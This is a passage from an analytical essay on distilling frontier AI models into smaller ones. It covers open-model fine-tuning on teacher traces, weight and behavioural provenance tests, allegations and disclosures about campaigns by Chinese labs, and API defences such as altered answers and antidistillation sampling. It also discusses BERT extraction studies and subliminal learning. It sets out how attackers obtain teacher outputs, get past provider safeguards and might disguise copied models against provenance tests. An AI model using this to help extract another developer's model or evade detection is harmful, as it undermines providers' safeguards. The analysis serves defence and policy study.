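Fine-tuning on another model's traces has since become routine. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) groups the s1 data with three similar collections, Sky-T1, Bespoke-Stratos and OpenThoughts, and describes fine-tuning alone as enough for competitive performance in smaller models, meaning those with around 32 billion weights.

Gemini's API returned full reasoning traces when Muennighoff and colleagues built s1. Frontier APIs now mostly withhold them, so an attacker can no longer simply repeat s1 with a current frontier model as the teacher.

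In *TraceForge*, the most recent test of an open model on frontier outputs, Wang (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B-Base on several sets of 5,000 coding examples. One set came from a public collection of sessions with Anthropic's Fable 5 that included the model's reasoning. Two others paired a frontier model's answers with substitute reasoning in the style of the Qwen family. The scores are the percentage of programming problems solved at the first attempt on two standard tests.

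| Source of the 5,000 examples | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, answers and reasoning | 64.6 | 52.4 |
| Fable 5 answers, Qwen-style reasoning | 68.3 | 59.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol answers, Qwen-style reasoning | 59.2 | 60.1 |
| Qwen3.8-Max, answers and reasoning | 47.0 | 24.6 |

These numbers need care because Wang ran each condition once and did not report the untrained base's score, so readers can't tell how much any teacher added. The first model in the table also fell to 33.5 on HumanEval+ partway through training before it recovered, which makes a lead of 4 points hard to trust. Wang also promotes a data service that sells such traces. On three general tests that don't call for reasoning, all versions scored within 1.6 points of each other.

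In the first two rows, the model did slightly better when the reasoning resembled its own family's writing than when it came from Fable 5. If that holds up, an attacker could adapt the data to an open starting model and would have less reason to look for one that already resembles the teacher. Wang acknowledges that the experiment doesn't separate style from other differences between the sets.

Wang also repeats a common belief that Qwen3.5's training included a lot of text from Claude models. This is hearsay, but if it is true, some open models that anyone can download would also give an attacker a head start in distilling Claude.

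Hobbyists also do this kind of training. In spring 2026 a user called Jackrong published a 27-billion-weight Qwen3.5 model fine-tuned on Claude Opus 4.6 reasoning. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, showed about 87,000 downloads of the main version and 167,000 of one packaged for ordinary computers. The model's card links to the complete training code and a guide for beginners, according to a copy another user posted on Hugging Face as *Qwen3.5-27B-Claude-4.6-Opus-Reasoning-Distilled*. A group called TeichAI has published a phone-scale version, which Featherless' *TeichAI/Qwen3.5-4B-Claude-Opus-Reasoning-Distill* (2026) lists at 4.5 billion weights.

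Downloads measure interest, and the reported scores are mixed. *Claude‑Opus‑4.6 Distilled Qwen3.5 v2*, a post on the blog Old Zhang's AI Learning, describes a second version of Jackrong's model, trained on about 14,000 examples of general reasoning. Its reasoning was 24% shorter and its programming score stayed at 96.9%, but its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 7.2%. Gudibande and colleagues saw the same kind of loss in 2023.

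Better evidence about small models comes from a narrow task with no teacher involved. *An Execution-Verified Multi-Language Benchmark for Code Semantic Reasoning* (2026) fine-tuned open Qwen coding models on 8,454 programs to identify which functions a program calls as it runs. The F1 score combines the share of calls a model finds with the share of its answers that are right. The 32-billion-weight model scored 71.2 and the 1.5-billion-weight model 65.1. Claude Opus 4.6, with no training on the task, scored 72.9, and GPT-5.4 scored 60.0.

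So a free model smaller than either variant of Gemini Nano beat one frontier model of its day and came within 8 points of another, though only the small model had been trained for the task. The researchers warn that most of the gain came from fixing bookkeeping errors, and that 8,454 programs can't teach a model to reason about code if it lacks the capacity. Gudibande and colleagues ran into the same limit, which would also apply to a shipped student of that size.

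### What else comes with an open model

An open model is also easier for an attacker to work with, because its developer usually publishes the weights at the precision used for training, whereas a student copied from a device may be quantised. Featherless, for example, lists the TeichAI model at 16 bits per weight.

Many developers also publish a base checkpoint, the model as it stood after pretraining and before it learned to chat or follow instructions. Wang started from one. An attacker who extracts a shipped student normally gets only the finished model, and has to train over whatever habits its developer wanted for summaries and spelling corrections. The advantage of a base checkpoint may be small, since Muennighoff and colleagues did well starting from a model that already followed instructions.

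The choice of sizes probably matters more. The Qwen family alone supplied starting models of 1.5, 4, 9, 27 and 32 billion weights in the experiments and releases above. An attacker can test a recipe on a small model, then run it on the largest one they can afford. A shipped student comes only in the one or two sizes that fit its devices. Free training software also supports common open models at release or soon after, whereas someone who copies a model in a private format has to adapt the tools to it.

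Licensing is less of an obstacle to building on an open model than it was in 2023, when Meta licensed LLaMA for non-commercial use only and Alpaca inherited the restriction. Featherless lists TeichAI's model under Apache 2.0, which permits modification and commercial use. But a licence for the starting model doesn't cover the teacher's answers. Taori and colleagues also kept Alpaca non-commercial because OpenAI's terms forbade using its outputs to develop competing models. An attacker who distils Claude into Qwen can still breach Anthropic's terms, but avoids putting unlicensed weights in the product.

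### Evidence in the weights

A model that started from stolen weights may carry evidence of it. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight very little, so a descendant stays close to its parent, while two models that began from different random numbers have almost nothing in common, weight by weight. One way to measure this is the cosine similarity between the two lists of weights $a$ and $b$:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}.$$

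This measure is 1 when the lists are proportional and close to 0 when they are unrelated. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports 0.9998 between Llama 2 and a fine-tuned descendant, 0.998 between the original Mistral 7B and a copy quantised to about 4 bits, and 0.003 between that copy and an unrelated model of the same shape. Rounding the weights to fit a device therefore does very little to hide which model they came from.

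Their tool combines this measure with three others. They tested it on 13 models whose publishers had documented the parent, with eight candidate parents to choose from. It identified the right parent for all 13 and raised no false alarms on 107 unrelated pairs. The sample is small, so even if the pairs were independent, zero errors in 107 would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 3%.

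*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) reports similar success with a test that produces an exact p-value, the probability of seeing so much similarity if the two models had started from independent random weights. The test simulates copies of each model that would have been just as likely under independent training, then checks how unusual the real pair is among them. The researchers ran it on all 210 pairs of 21 open-weight models and identified every related pair, including cases where one model had gone through long further training.

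In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) examined more than 110 pairs of models and found that older methods of detecting related models often can't tell two sizes of the same series from two unrelated models. That shouldn't matter much for a stolen student, because the thief's model would share its starting weights with the original, and the study found that the older methods recognise this relationship reliably.

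These tests are a greater risk to an attacker who starts from a shipped student than to one who starts from an open model. As Bin Adil and Aamir point out, comparing weights cannot detect distillation, because a student's weights need not be related to its teacher's. If an attacker distils a frontier model into Qwen, a weight test will show only that the result descends from Qwen, which the licence allows. If the attacker starts from a shipped student, the same test can identify the developer whose model they copied.

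When the suspect model is available only through an API, the developer has to compare behaviour instead. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, do this with short random prompts that have no obvious continuation. They send the same $T$ prompts to the suspected parent $f$ and the suspect $g$, and count how often both produce the same next token:

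$$\mu = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_j) = g(x_j)\big].$$

Any two language models sometimes agree, so Nikolić and colleagues calculate the same figure for a set of unrelated control models. They conclude that $g$ descends from $f$ only if $f$ agrees with $g$ significantly more often than every control does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the suspected parent agrees on 50% of prompts and the closest control on 45%. With 500 prompts, a gap that size would arise by chance about 6% of the time, which just misses the usual 5% threshold for significance. With 3,000 prompts, it would arise by chance about once in 20,000 times.

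They tried the method on more than 600 models of 30 million to 4 billion weights, including sizes that run on phones. With 3,000 prompts, the method found 80–90% of the true descendants, and 90–95% of the models it flagged were true descendants. When the researchers named one suspected parent in advance, as the developer of a stolen student would, false accusations almost disappeared.

The test produced both false negatives and false positives. Heavy retraining can change a descendant so much that the test no longer detects its parent. Unrelated models can also look alike because they learned from similar data. That is a particular risk here, because a shipped student and an independent Qwen model trained on the same teacher's answers might agree unusually often. A fair test would need control models that had also learned from that teacher.

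A developer may be able to get around this problem with its own training records. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses the fact that later training examples weaken a model's memory of earlier ones. Because the developer shuffled the examples at random, only a descendant of that training run, and not a model that merely learned from the same teacher, should show memories that fade in that order.

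Behavioural tests are still weaker than tests with access to the weights, and *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) cites a significant performance gap between the two. An attacker who expects a test can also try to disguise the model. Nikolić and colleagues exclude that case from their study, and Bin Adil and Aamir note that published attacks have defeated fingerprints that researchers had thought robust. *Independence Tests for Language Models* proposes a further test designed to survive such disguises, but it does not give exact p-values.

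### An attacker who never releases the model

All of these tests need the suspect model's weights, its answers or text it has written. An attacker who keeps the model on private machines and uses it only internally exposes none of these. A criminal group, an intelligence service or a company that wants help with its own code might work this way. The developer of the stolen student would then need a leak or a court order before it could run a test. For these attackers, the risk of a provenance test is a weak reason to prefer an open model.

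The risk of being caught is a better reason to start from an open model for anyone who wants customers or a reputation. Outsiders already look for copied weights without waiting for the injured company to act. Bin Adil and Aamir report that in July 2025 an anonymous group found a correlation of 0.927 between patterns in the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Unrelated models typically show 0.3 to 0.7. Huawei denied that it had derived its model from Qwen, and the dispute reached the international press. If a lab publishes its weights, as DeepSeek does, outsiders could check them for a stolen starting model for as long as copies exist, including with tests not yet invented. If a company only sells access, outsiders would have to rely on behavioural tests, which are less reliable.

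## The case that the attacker's own large model and access to the teacher decide the outcome

The first two views disagree about which small model an attacker should start from. A third view is that this choice hardly matters, because the companies accused of distilling frontier models on a large scale train large models of their own and would start from those. They can't produce the teacher's answers themselves, so the outcome depends on how many answers they obtain and how much information those answers contain.

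An attacker's own model can be much larger than an on-device student. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 from V3, which has 671 billion weights. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 has about a trillion and MiniMax's M2 has 230 billion, while the larger variant of Gemini Nano has around 4 billion. Gudibande and colleagues found that using a larger base model improved an imitation model more than training on extra conversations did. In the invented figures that illustrated the head start, a larger open model overtook the shipped student after about 700 examples.

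A company that has its own 671-billion-weight model has little use for the weights of a 4-billion-weight student. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights a model already has, and the student's weights don't fit into the larger model. Researchers have ways of growing a small model into a larger one, but the company would be giving up its own model, which is a much better starting point.

The company could instead use the copied student as a second teacher. It would have the student's probabilities for every token, without a quota, which no frontier API offers. But the student is a small model, and the company's own model is probably already better at coding and agentic work, so training it to match the student on that work would mostly pass on the student's mistakes.

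Even a company that wants a phone-sized model can get one another way, by training its large model on the teacher's answers and then distilling that model into a small one. It can use both soft-label and on-policy distillation for the second step, because it has its own model's weights. DeepSeek did something similar in January 2025, when it fine-tuned six open Qwen and Llama models of 1.5 to 70 billion weights on about 800,000 examples produced with its own models.

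This argument doesn't apply to attackers without a large model, such as hobbyists or small companies, for whom the choice between a shipped student and an open model still matters. It also depends on the accused companies having gained a lot from their teachers' answers, which is harder to establish than the companies' size.

### The allegations against DeepSeek

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. Nine days later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had seen some evidence of distillation and suspected DeepSeek. OpenAI did not publish the evidence. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, also publicly accused DeepSeek of distillation that month, as Wildeford recalls in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*.

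When Nature published DeepSeek's paper on R1 in September 2025, the company denied that R1 had learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models. It attributed R1's abilities to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. It also wrote that it had not deliberately put OpenAI's outputs into V3's pretraining data, but that some web pages it had collected contained many answers from OpenAI's models. V3 might therefore have learned from those models indirectly.

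Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, told a House committee in written testimony that DeepSeek had carried out a distillation attack to create R1. He added that DeepSeek had described in a paper how it used external data to improve the model. That description is not an admission of distillation, because "external data" could cover ordinary web pages as well as answers from an API.

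OpenAI made a more specific accusation on 12 February 2026, in a memo to the House select committee on China. According to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI wrote that DeepSeek was using distillation in "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs' work, and that it had detected new methods of hiding this. OpenAI also said it had observed accounts associated with DeepSeek employees, according to a Reuters report in The News. Its first public statement had not linked the activity to the company's staff.

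On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models since at least late 2024, and called distillation the core of these companies' strategy. They also called DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the cost of acquiring the data.

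The agencies list twelve American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and most of the twelve did not yet exist in January.

| Source model in the advisory | Public release | Out before R1? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Yes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Yes |
| "GPT-4 Mini" | July 2024, if this means GPT-4o mini | Probably |
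| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview and Flash Preview | April 2025 | No |
| "GPT-4 Nano" | April 2025, if this means GPT-4.1 nano | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | No |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | No |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | No |

At most three of the twelve could have helped to train the original R1. The agencies may have meant later versions, since DeepSeek released updates to V3 in March 2025 and to R1 in May 2025. Claude 3.7 came out early enough to contribute to either update. But Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 came out after both updates and after the agencies' period had ended, so they could only have contributed to later releases in the V3 series.

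These errors make the advisory a poor guide to how DeepSeek built the model that prompted the first allegation. Its list may mix models that DeepSeek queried at any time with models whose answers DeepSeek trained on. The errors don't clear DeepSeek, because GPT-4o was available throughout and the agencies may have evidence they can't publish.

### The disclosures of 2026

Anthropic published the first detailed figures on 23 February 2026. It said DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It based the attributions on technical records such as request metadata, and said it had traced some DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for only about 1% of the exchanges.

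In June, Anthropic wrote to two US senators about Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, the letter attributed more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June to operators linked to the company. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports much larger numbers and names seven Chinese companies. All the figures in the table are minimums.

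| Company | February report | September report | Period of the September figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | none | 151 million | May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July 2026 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no figure | |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | none | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 |
| Xiaomi | none | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 |
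| SenseTime | none | no figure | |

The companies' totals cover different periods, so they are hard to compare, but DeepSeek's volume clearly grew. At its July rate of about 860,000 exchanges a day, DeepSeek would have matched its February figure in around four hours.

An exchange is not necessarily a training example. Anthropic says that DeepSeek and Moonshot forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers, and that Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges. Zhipu used most of its traffic to clean up text it had already collected. Companies also used Claude to grade other models' answers and to write training software, both of which can help a developer without distillation in the sense used here.

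On 30 September, in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, OpenAI accused Moonshot of involvement in a campaign to extract its models' protected reasoning, the internal working that OpenAI withholds from users. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that OpenAI observed 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July and stopped the campaign on 28 July. OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot, but gave no technical evidence for this and did not know whether all of the activity was connected.

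Sixteen thousand prompts is about a thousandth of the traffic Anthropic disclosed in February. But each reasoning trace may be much more useful for training than an ordinary answer. Muennighoff and colleagues collected 59,000 traces for s1 and trained on only 1,000 of them.

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded to Anthropic's February allegations when TechInformed reported them. China's Ministry of Commerce replied to the advisory the day after its publication, calling the accusations "groundless and legally unsound", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that the ministry also argued that distillation is a neutral and widely used technique. Anthropic agrees that distillation is legitimate in itself, but objects to deception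 and unauthorised use.

Some outside evidence supports the accusers. The Stack reported on a paper by eight researchers that suggested Moonshot may have obtained hidden reasoning from leading American models. The paper also implicated Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

### How much the teacher's answers contributed

Evidence that a company queried Claude millions of times does not show how much the answers improved its models. Measuring that would require training the same model with and without Claude's answers, and no one appears to have published such a test for any of the accused companies.

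The most careful independent estimate is Nathan Lambert's *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published in his newsletter Interconnects after Anthropic's February report. He judged that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model. Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, he estimated 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax together, which he considered enough to meaningfully improve a model's training after pretraining. For comparison, the fine-tuning set for Olmo 3, an open model he had worked on, contained about 20 billion tokens.

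Lambert still doubted that distillation was a crucial factor. Training on a particular teacher's answers sometimes makes a student worse, and finding out which answers help is a research problem. The best models also now need large-scale reinforcement learning. Most of the computing for that goes into generating the model's own attempts, and another company's answers can't replace them.

His estimate for DeepSeek is now out of date. If exchanges are as long as he assumed, DeepSeek's 12.1 million in July would be 120 to 300 billion tokens, and Alibaba's 151 million would be 1.5 to 3.8 trillion. DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. The amounts are no longer negligible, although his assumption may not hold for these campaigns and the companies may have kept only part of the text.

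Anthropic goes further than Lambert, saying its own research found that distillation can bring large gains in coding, reasoning and tool use with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. If so, the largest campaigns had more than enough exchanges, and a head start equivalent to tens of thousands more would have made no difference. But Anthropic has a commercial interest here, and it does not report the size of the gains.

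Scores on general tests don't settle the question either. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, compares the best American and Chinese models on an index that combines more than 50 tests. The gap fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, when R1 came out, then widened to about 9 by November 2025. Most of the narrowing happened before the period when the agencies say the campaigns took place, and the gap grew during that period. SCSP warns that the scores can't separate the effect of distillation from the effect of Chinese companies' own engineering.

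A later comparison puts Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 158 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 163. The US agencies say Moonshot used a significant amount of Fable 5 data to train K3. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* that researchers disputed the earlier American claims about K3 for lack of evidence, and that some credited Moonshot's technical innovations.

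Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and the argument over K3 was already under way by 23 July. If Moonshot did use Fable 5's answers, it had at most about six weeks to add them, so it must have been training a large model it had already mostly built. On the third view, a capable attacker would work this way.

These companies may lack computing power more than they lack answers. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from another think tank, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes Chinese developers as well supplied with talent, energy and data but far behind in computing because of export controls. Lambert calls distillation a shortcut to more compute, since the provider's processors generate the training text. A copied phone model is also the product of computing that its developer paid for, but a company with a much larger model can't readily make use of that computing.

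### No mention of a copied on-device model

None of these accounts appears to mention a model copied from a phone, laptop or browser. They describe API traffic, purchased transcripts and the training of the companies' own models. The closest case is GPT-oss-20b, which the US agencies list among the models that Moonshot distilled. OpenAI publishes its weights, so anyone can download it and run it on a good laptop. The agencies list it, alongside models such as GPT-5, as a source of training material and not as the model Moonshot started from.

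The lack of any mention is only modest evidence that nobody has used a shipped student this way, because a provider can see the requests that reach its servers but not which weights an attacker trains on the answers. Anthropic would see the same traffic whether the attacker trained Qwen or a copied student.

Providers sometimes learn more than that. Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, and that SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs. In such cases, Anthropic might have noticed if the attacker had started from an unusual model. But an attacker with less to spend would have more reason to use such a model, and would be less likely to appear in a report about industrial-scale campaigns.

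### What a provider controls at the API

If access to the teacher decides the outcome, the provider's main defence is to control what its API returns. The strictest control is to sell no access at all. Anthropic says it has not observed any distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the general public can't use. But selling access is these companies' business, and Lambert doesn't expect any leading lab to stop soon.

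Frontier APIs already mostly withhold the reasoning traces that made s1 work. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic said in October that, in early results, its latest safeguards had cut the number of reasoning tokens distillers extracted by 90% to 99%.

A 99% cut in exchanges would still leave a large campaign with data to train on. DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges would fall to about 121,000, roughly twice the number of traces behind s1, and Alibaba's 151 million would fall to about 1.5 million. An attacker can also pair a frontier model's answers with reasoning written by another model, as Wang did in TraceForge, though that experiment was too small to show how much is lost.

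*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that authorised distillation can use the teacher's internal probabilities and activations. Withholding these at the API restricts every attacker, whatever model they start from, but it doesn't remove what a shipped student may already have learned from soft labels.

**Altered answers.** The US agencies recommend that providers subtly change the answers they give suspected distillers, so that the answers are less useful as training data. Providers have to identify distillers accurately, because customers they wrongly suspect will get worse answers without knowing why.

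Customers may object to a defence against distillation that works in secret. According to Willison (2026), Anthropic announced in June 2026 that it would silently alter some answers to questions about AI research, a change it estimated would affect about 0.03% of traffic. It withdrew the policy after an outcry from researchers. Willison describes the policy's purpose as slowing certain research rather than preventing distillation, but the same objection would apply.

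A single provider's controls may also send an attacker to another provider. Anthropic says that Zhipu first tried to distil Fable 5's cybersecurity skills, gave up when safeguards degraded the results, and turned to an older Claude model and another American lab's leading model. This account supports the claim that access to the teacher matters, but it also means that no provider can decide the outcome alone while others sell models of similar ability.

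Tighter controls could make a shipped student more valuable to some attackers by making the teacher's answers scarcer. In the invented example, cutting the number of teacher answers by 99%, from 16 million to 160,000, would raise the student's lead over an open model of the same size from almost nothing to about 0.6 points. That lead would still be of little use to a company with a large model, but it could matter to an attacker who can only train a small one.

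### Antidistillation sampling

*Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to alter answers without identifying the attacker. The provider changes how the teacher picks each token, so that its reasoning traces still lead to good answers but make poor training data. The provider judges which tokens would harm a student by using a proxy student, a small model that stands in for whatever model the attacker is training.

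Let $\theta_P$ be the proxy's weights and $\ell(\theta_P)$ its loss on a task that the provider wants to protect, such as mathematics. If the proxy took a very small training step on token $v$, its loss would change in proportion to

$$\Delta(v) = \big\langle \nabla \ell(\theta_P),\; \nabla_{\theta} \log \pi_{\theta_P}(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \big\rangle.$$

The first gradient is the direction in which the proxy's weights would have to move to make it worse at the task. The second is the direction in which training on $v$ would move them. A positive $\Delta(v)$ means that the two broadly agree, so training on $v$ would harm the proxy. The teacher then samples from an adjusted distribution,

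$$\tilde q(v) \propto q(v)\, e^{\lambda \Delta(v)},$$

where $q$ holds the teacher's ordinary probabilities and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the poisoning. At $\lambda = 0$ the teacher behaves normally.

Computing the second gradient for every token in the vocabulary would cost far too much. Savani and colleagues avoid this with an approximation. The provider calculates $\nabla \ell(\theta_P)$ once and makes a second copy of the proxy, moved a small distance $\epsilon$ in that direction, which makes it slightly worse at the task. Then

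$$\Delta(v) \approx \frac{\log \pi_{\theta_P + \epsilon \nabla \ell(\theta_P)}(v \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\theta_P}(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{\epsilon}.$$

The provider runs two copies of a small model alongside the teacher, one original and one damaged. A token is harmful to learn from if the damaged copy favours it more than the original does. Each run scores every token in the vocabulary at once.

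In the invented example below, the teacher is choosing a word to begin the next step of a solution.

| Next token | Teacher's probability | $\lambda\Delta$ | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "So" | 0.60 | −0.5 | 0.39 |
| "Then" | 0.30 | 0 | 0.32 |
| "Hence" | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.29 |

A customer would barely notice the change, since all three words fit. At other points in an answer, the less likely token is a mistake. If the teacher gives a correct digit 98% and a wrong one 2%, the same adjustments of −0.5 and 1.0 would raise the wrong digit to about 8%. The provider must therefore trade protection against the quality of the answers honest customers get.

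Savani and colleagues report that, at the same teacher accuracy, students learned much less from traces altered by the method than from ordinary ones. Their proxy was a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters and the student was a Llama model of similar size, so the effect carried over from one model family to another.

The provider doesn't know what model the attacker is training, so it adjusts the teacher's answers using the gradients of a proxy. The defence works if tokens that would harm the proxy also tend to harm the attacker's model. If the two effects are unrelated, the changes only add noise, which lowers the quality of the teacher's answers without targeting the weaknesses of the attacker's model. A match between two models of 3 billion weights is weak evidence of a match between one of them and a model with 671 billion.

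The defence also has to keep working after the attacker trains the student further. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) retested the method on a small Qwen student and concluded that reinforcement learning easily undoes such defences. The companies accused of large-scale distillation are well placed to do that training, and Lambert describes the Chinese labs' systems for it as excellent. Altered answers may therefore do more to stop a small attacker than a large one.

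A provider usually doesn't know which model an attacker will train, but it has the exact weights of any student it ships. It could use those weights as the proxy when it alters its traces, so that the traces do the most harm to anyone who starts from a copy of the student. No one appears to have tested this. If it worked, an open model from an unrelated family would be a safer starting point for the attacker than the student.

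## Does a student learn faster from the teacher it came from?

A defence tuned to a shipped student's weights would exploit its shared lineage with the teacher, meaning any link through common starting weights, training data, tokenizer or earlier distillation. Supporters of the head-start view hope that the same link helps the attacker. In the invented figures that illustrated their view, the student's only advantage was that its developer had already trained it. A stronger claim is that the student also learns more from each new answer because it shares a lineage with the teacher. If so, a shipped student could keep its advantage over an equally capable open model even when the attacker can make many queries.

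### Matched and mismatched pairs

*Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs* (Krishna, Tomar and colleagues, 2019) varied both the teacher and the model the student started from, which later work on distilling chatbots has mostly not done. Its teachers were built from BERT, a language model that Google had released openly in 2018. BERT turns a passage into numbers rather than writing text, and a small added layer turns those numbers into an answer. One teacher found the answer to a question in a given paragraph (a test called SQuAD), and another judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither (MNLI).

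The attacker had no real examples of either task. They sent the teachers largely nonsensical queries assembled from Wikipedia text, about 88,000 for SQuAD and 393,000 for MNLI, then fine-tuned a public copy of BERT on the answers. BERT comes in two sizes, base and large, so there were four pairings of teacher and student. The F1 score measures, out of 100, how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct answer.

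| Teacher built on | Attacker starts from | MNLI (% correct) | SQuAD (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | BERT-large | 77.8 | 86.1 |
| BERT-base | BERT-large | 76.3 | 84.2 |
| BERT-base | BERT-base | 75.7 | 83.0 |
| BERT-large | BERT-base | 72.5 | 81.2 |

The larger starting model scored higher than the smaller one with both teachers, including the one built on BERT-base, whose starting weights it did not share. But its lead on MNLI was 5.3 points with the BERT-large teacher and 0.6 with the BERT-base teacher. If larger size and sharing the teacher's starting weights each add a fixed amount to the score, the first lead is the sum of the two effects and the second is the size effect minus the sharing effect. Size is then worth 2.95 points and sharing weights 2.35. The same calculation for SQuAD gives 3.05 and 1.85. By this estimate, sharing weights mattered less than size, but not much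 less.

The second figure may reflect BERT-base's difficulty imitating any larger model, rather than the effect of lineage. A shipped student distilling its own teacher most resembles the last row of the table, where a small model learned from a larger relative and scored lowest. But Krishna and colleagues did not try an unrelated model of BERT-base's size, so the table can't show whether the family connection helped.

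The study did test an unrelated model of the larger size, XLNet-large, which was a stronger language model than BERT-large and had a different design and tokenizer. Trained on the real SQuAD data, with no teacher, XLNet-large scored 92.8 on SQuAD, against 90.6 for BERT-large. Trained on the BERT-large teacher's answers about Wikipedia text, it scored 89.2, against 86.1 for the attacker who started from the teacher's own pretrained weights. XLNet's lead grew from 2.2 points to 3.1 when the answers came from a BERT teacher, though it should have shrunk if BERT-large had a special advantage in learning from one. With queries made of random words, the lead was 1.8 points.

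Starting from the stronger model also saved more than 350,000 queries. BERT-large, the teacher's closest possible relative, needed ten times as many queries as the unrelated XLNet to reach 89.4, and with five times as many it reached only 88.4. Krishna and colleagues conclude that attackers do best by fine-tuning a more powerful language model, and that matching the teacher's architecture is secondary.

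These were narrow models with short answers, and the attacker could download the teacher's starting weights, which nobody can do for Claude or GPT. Still, the result counts against the lineage claim, because an attacker with the teacher's starting weights did worse than one with a better model.

### What pretraining explains

Zhang and colleagues found a 58-point gap between two attacks on an image classifier. The gap is weaker evidence for lineage than it looks, because the network that did badly had no pretraining. To separate lineage from pretraining, the experiment would have needed a network pretrained equally well on another large set of images.

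Krishna and colleagues found a similar gap when they trained QANet, a small question-answering model with no language pretraining, on a BERT-large teacher's answers. QANet scored 79.5 when the questions came from SQuAD and 58.9 when they were the attacker's Wikipedia-based queries, a fall of more than 20 points. BERT-large lost only 4.5 points when trained on such queries instead of real SQuAD data. Pretraining seems to let a model learn from poor examples, and Gemma, Llama and Qwen have all had plenty of it.

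Zhang and colleagues also tested architecture alone, without pretrained weights, and got conflicting results. Against a ResNet-34 victim, a ResNet-34 that started untrained scored 20.1%, slightly below two networks of the same family but different sizes. In a second test, the attacker queried classifiers of clothing images with pure noise. The attacker whose architecture matched the victim's did best against all three victims, with 62.6% against 25.1% for the runner-up in the clearest case. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that an attacker can't just copy the victim's architecture and has to search for a good one. They also cite an earlier finding that extraction worsened when the victim did not start from the attacker's pretrained model, which fits the matching effect in the BERT table.

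### Subliminal learning

Evidence that lineage matters comes from research on subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a trait from data unrelated to that trait. In a 2025 study, Cloud and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls, had it write lists of numbers, removed everything except the numbers, and fine-tuned another copy of the original model on the lists. The copy then named owls as its favourite animal far more often than before. Because the lists contain no visible reference to owls, experiments like this can show what a related student learns from a teacher's text that an unrelated student would not.

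Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about why this happens, which Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, restate. Let $\theta_0$ be the weights that teacher and student both start from, and suppose that training changes the teacher's weights by a small amount $\Delta$. The student then trains to match some of the teacher's outputs, which need not concern what the teacher learned. Let $J$ hold the rates at which those outputs respond to each weight. The teacher's training has changed the outputs by about $J\Delta$, and a small training step that starts to close this gap moves the student's weights by

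$$\delta = \eta\, J^{\top} J \Delta,$$

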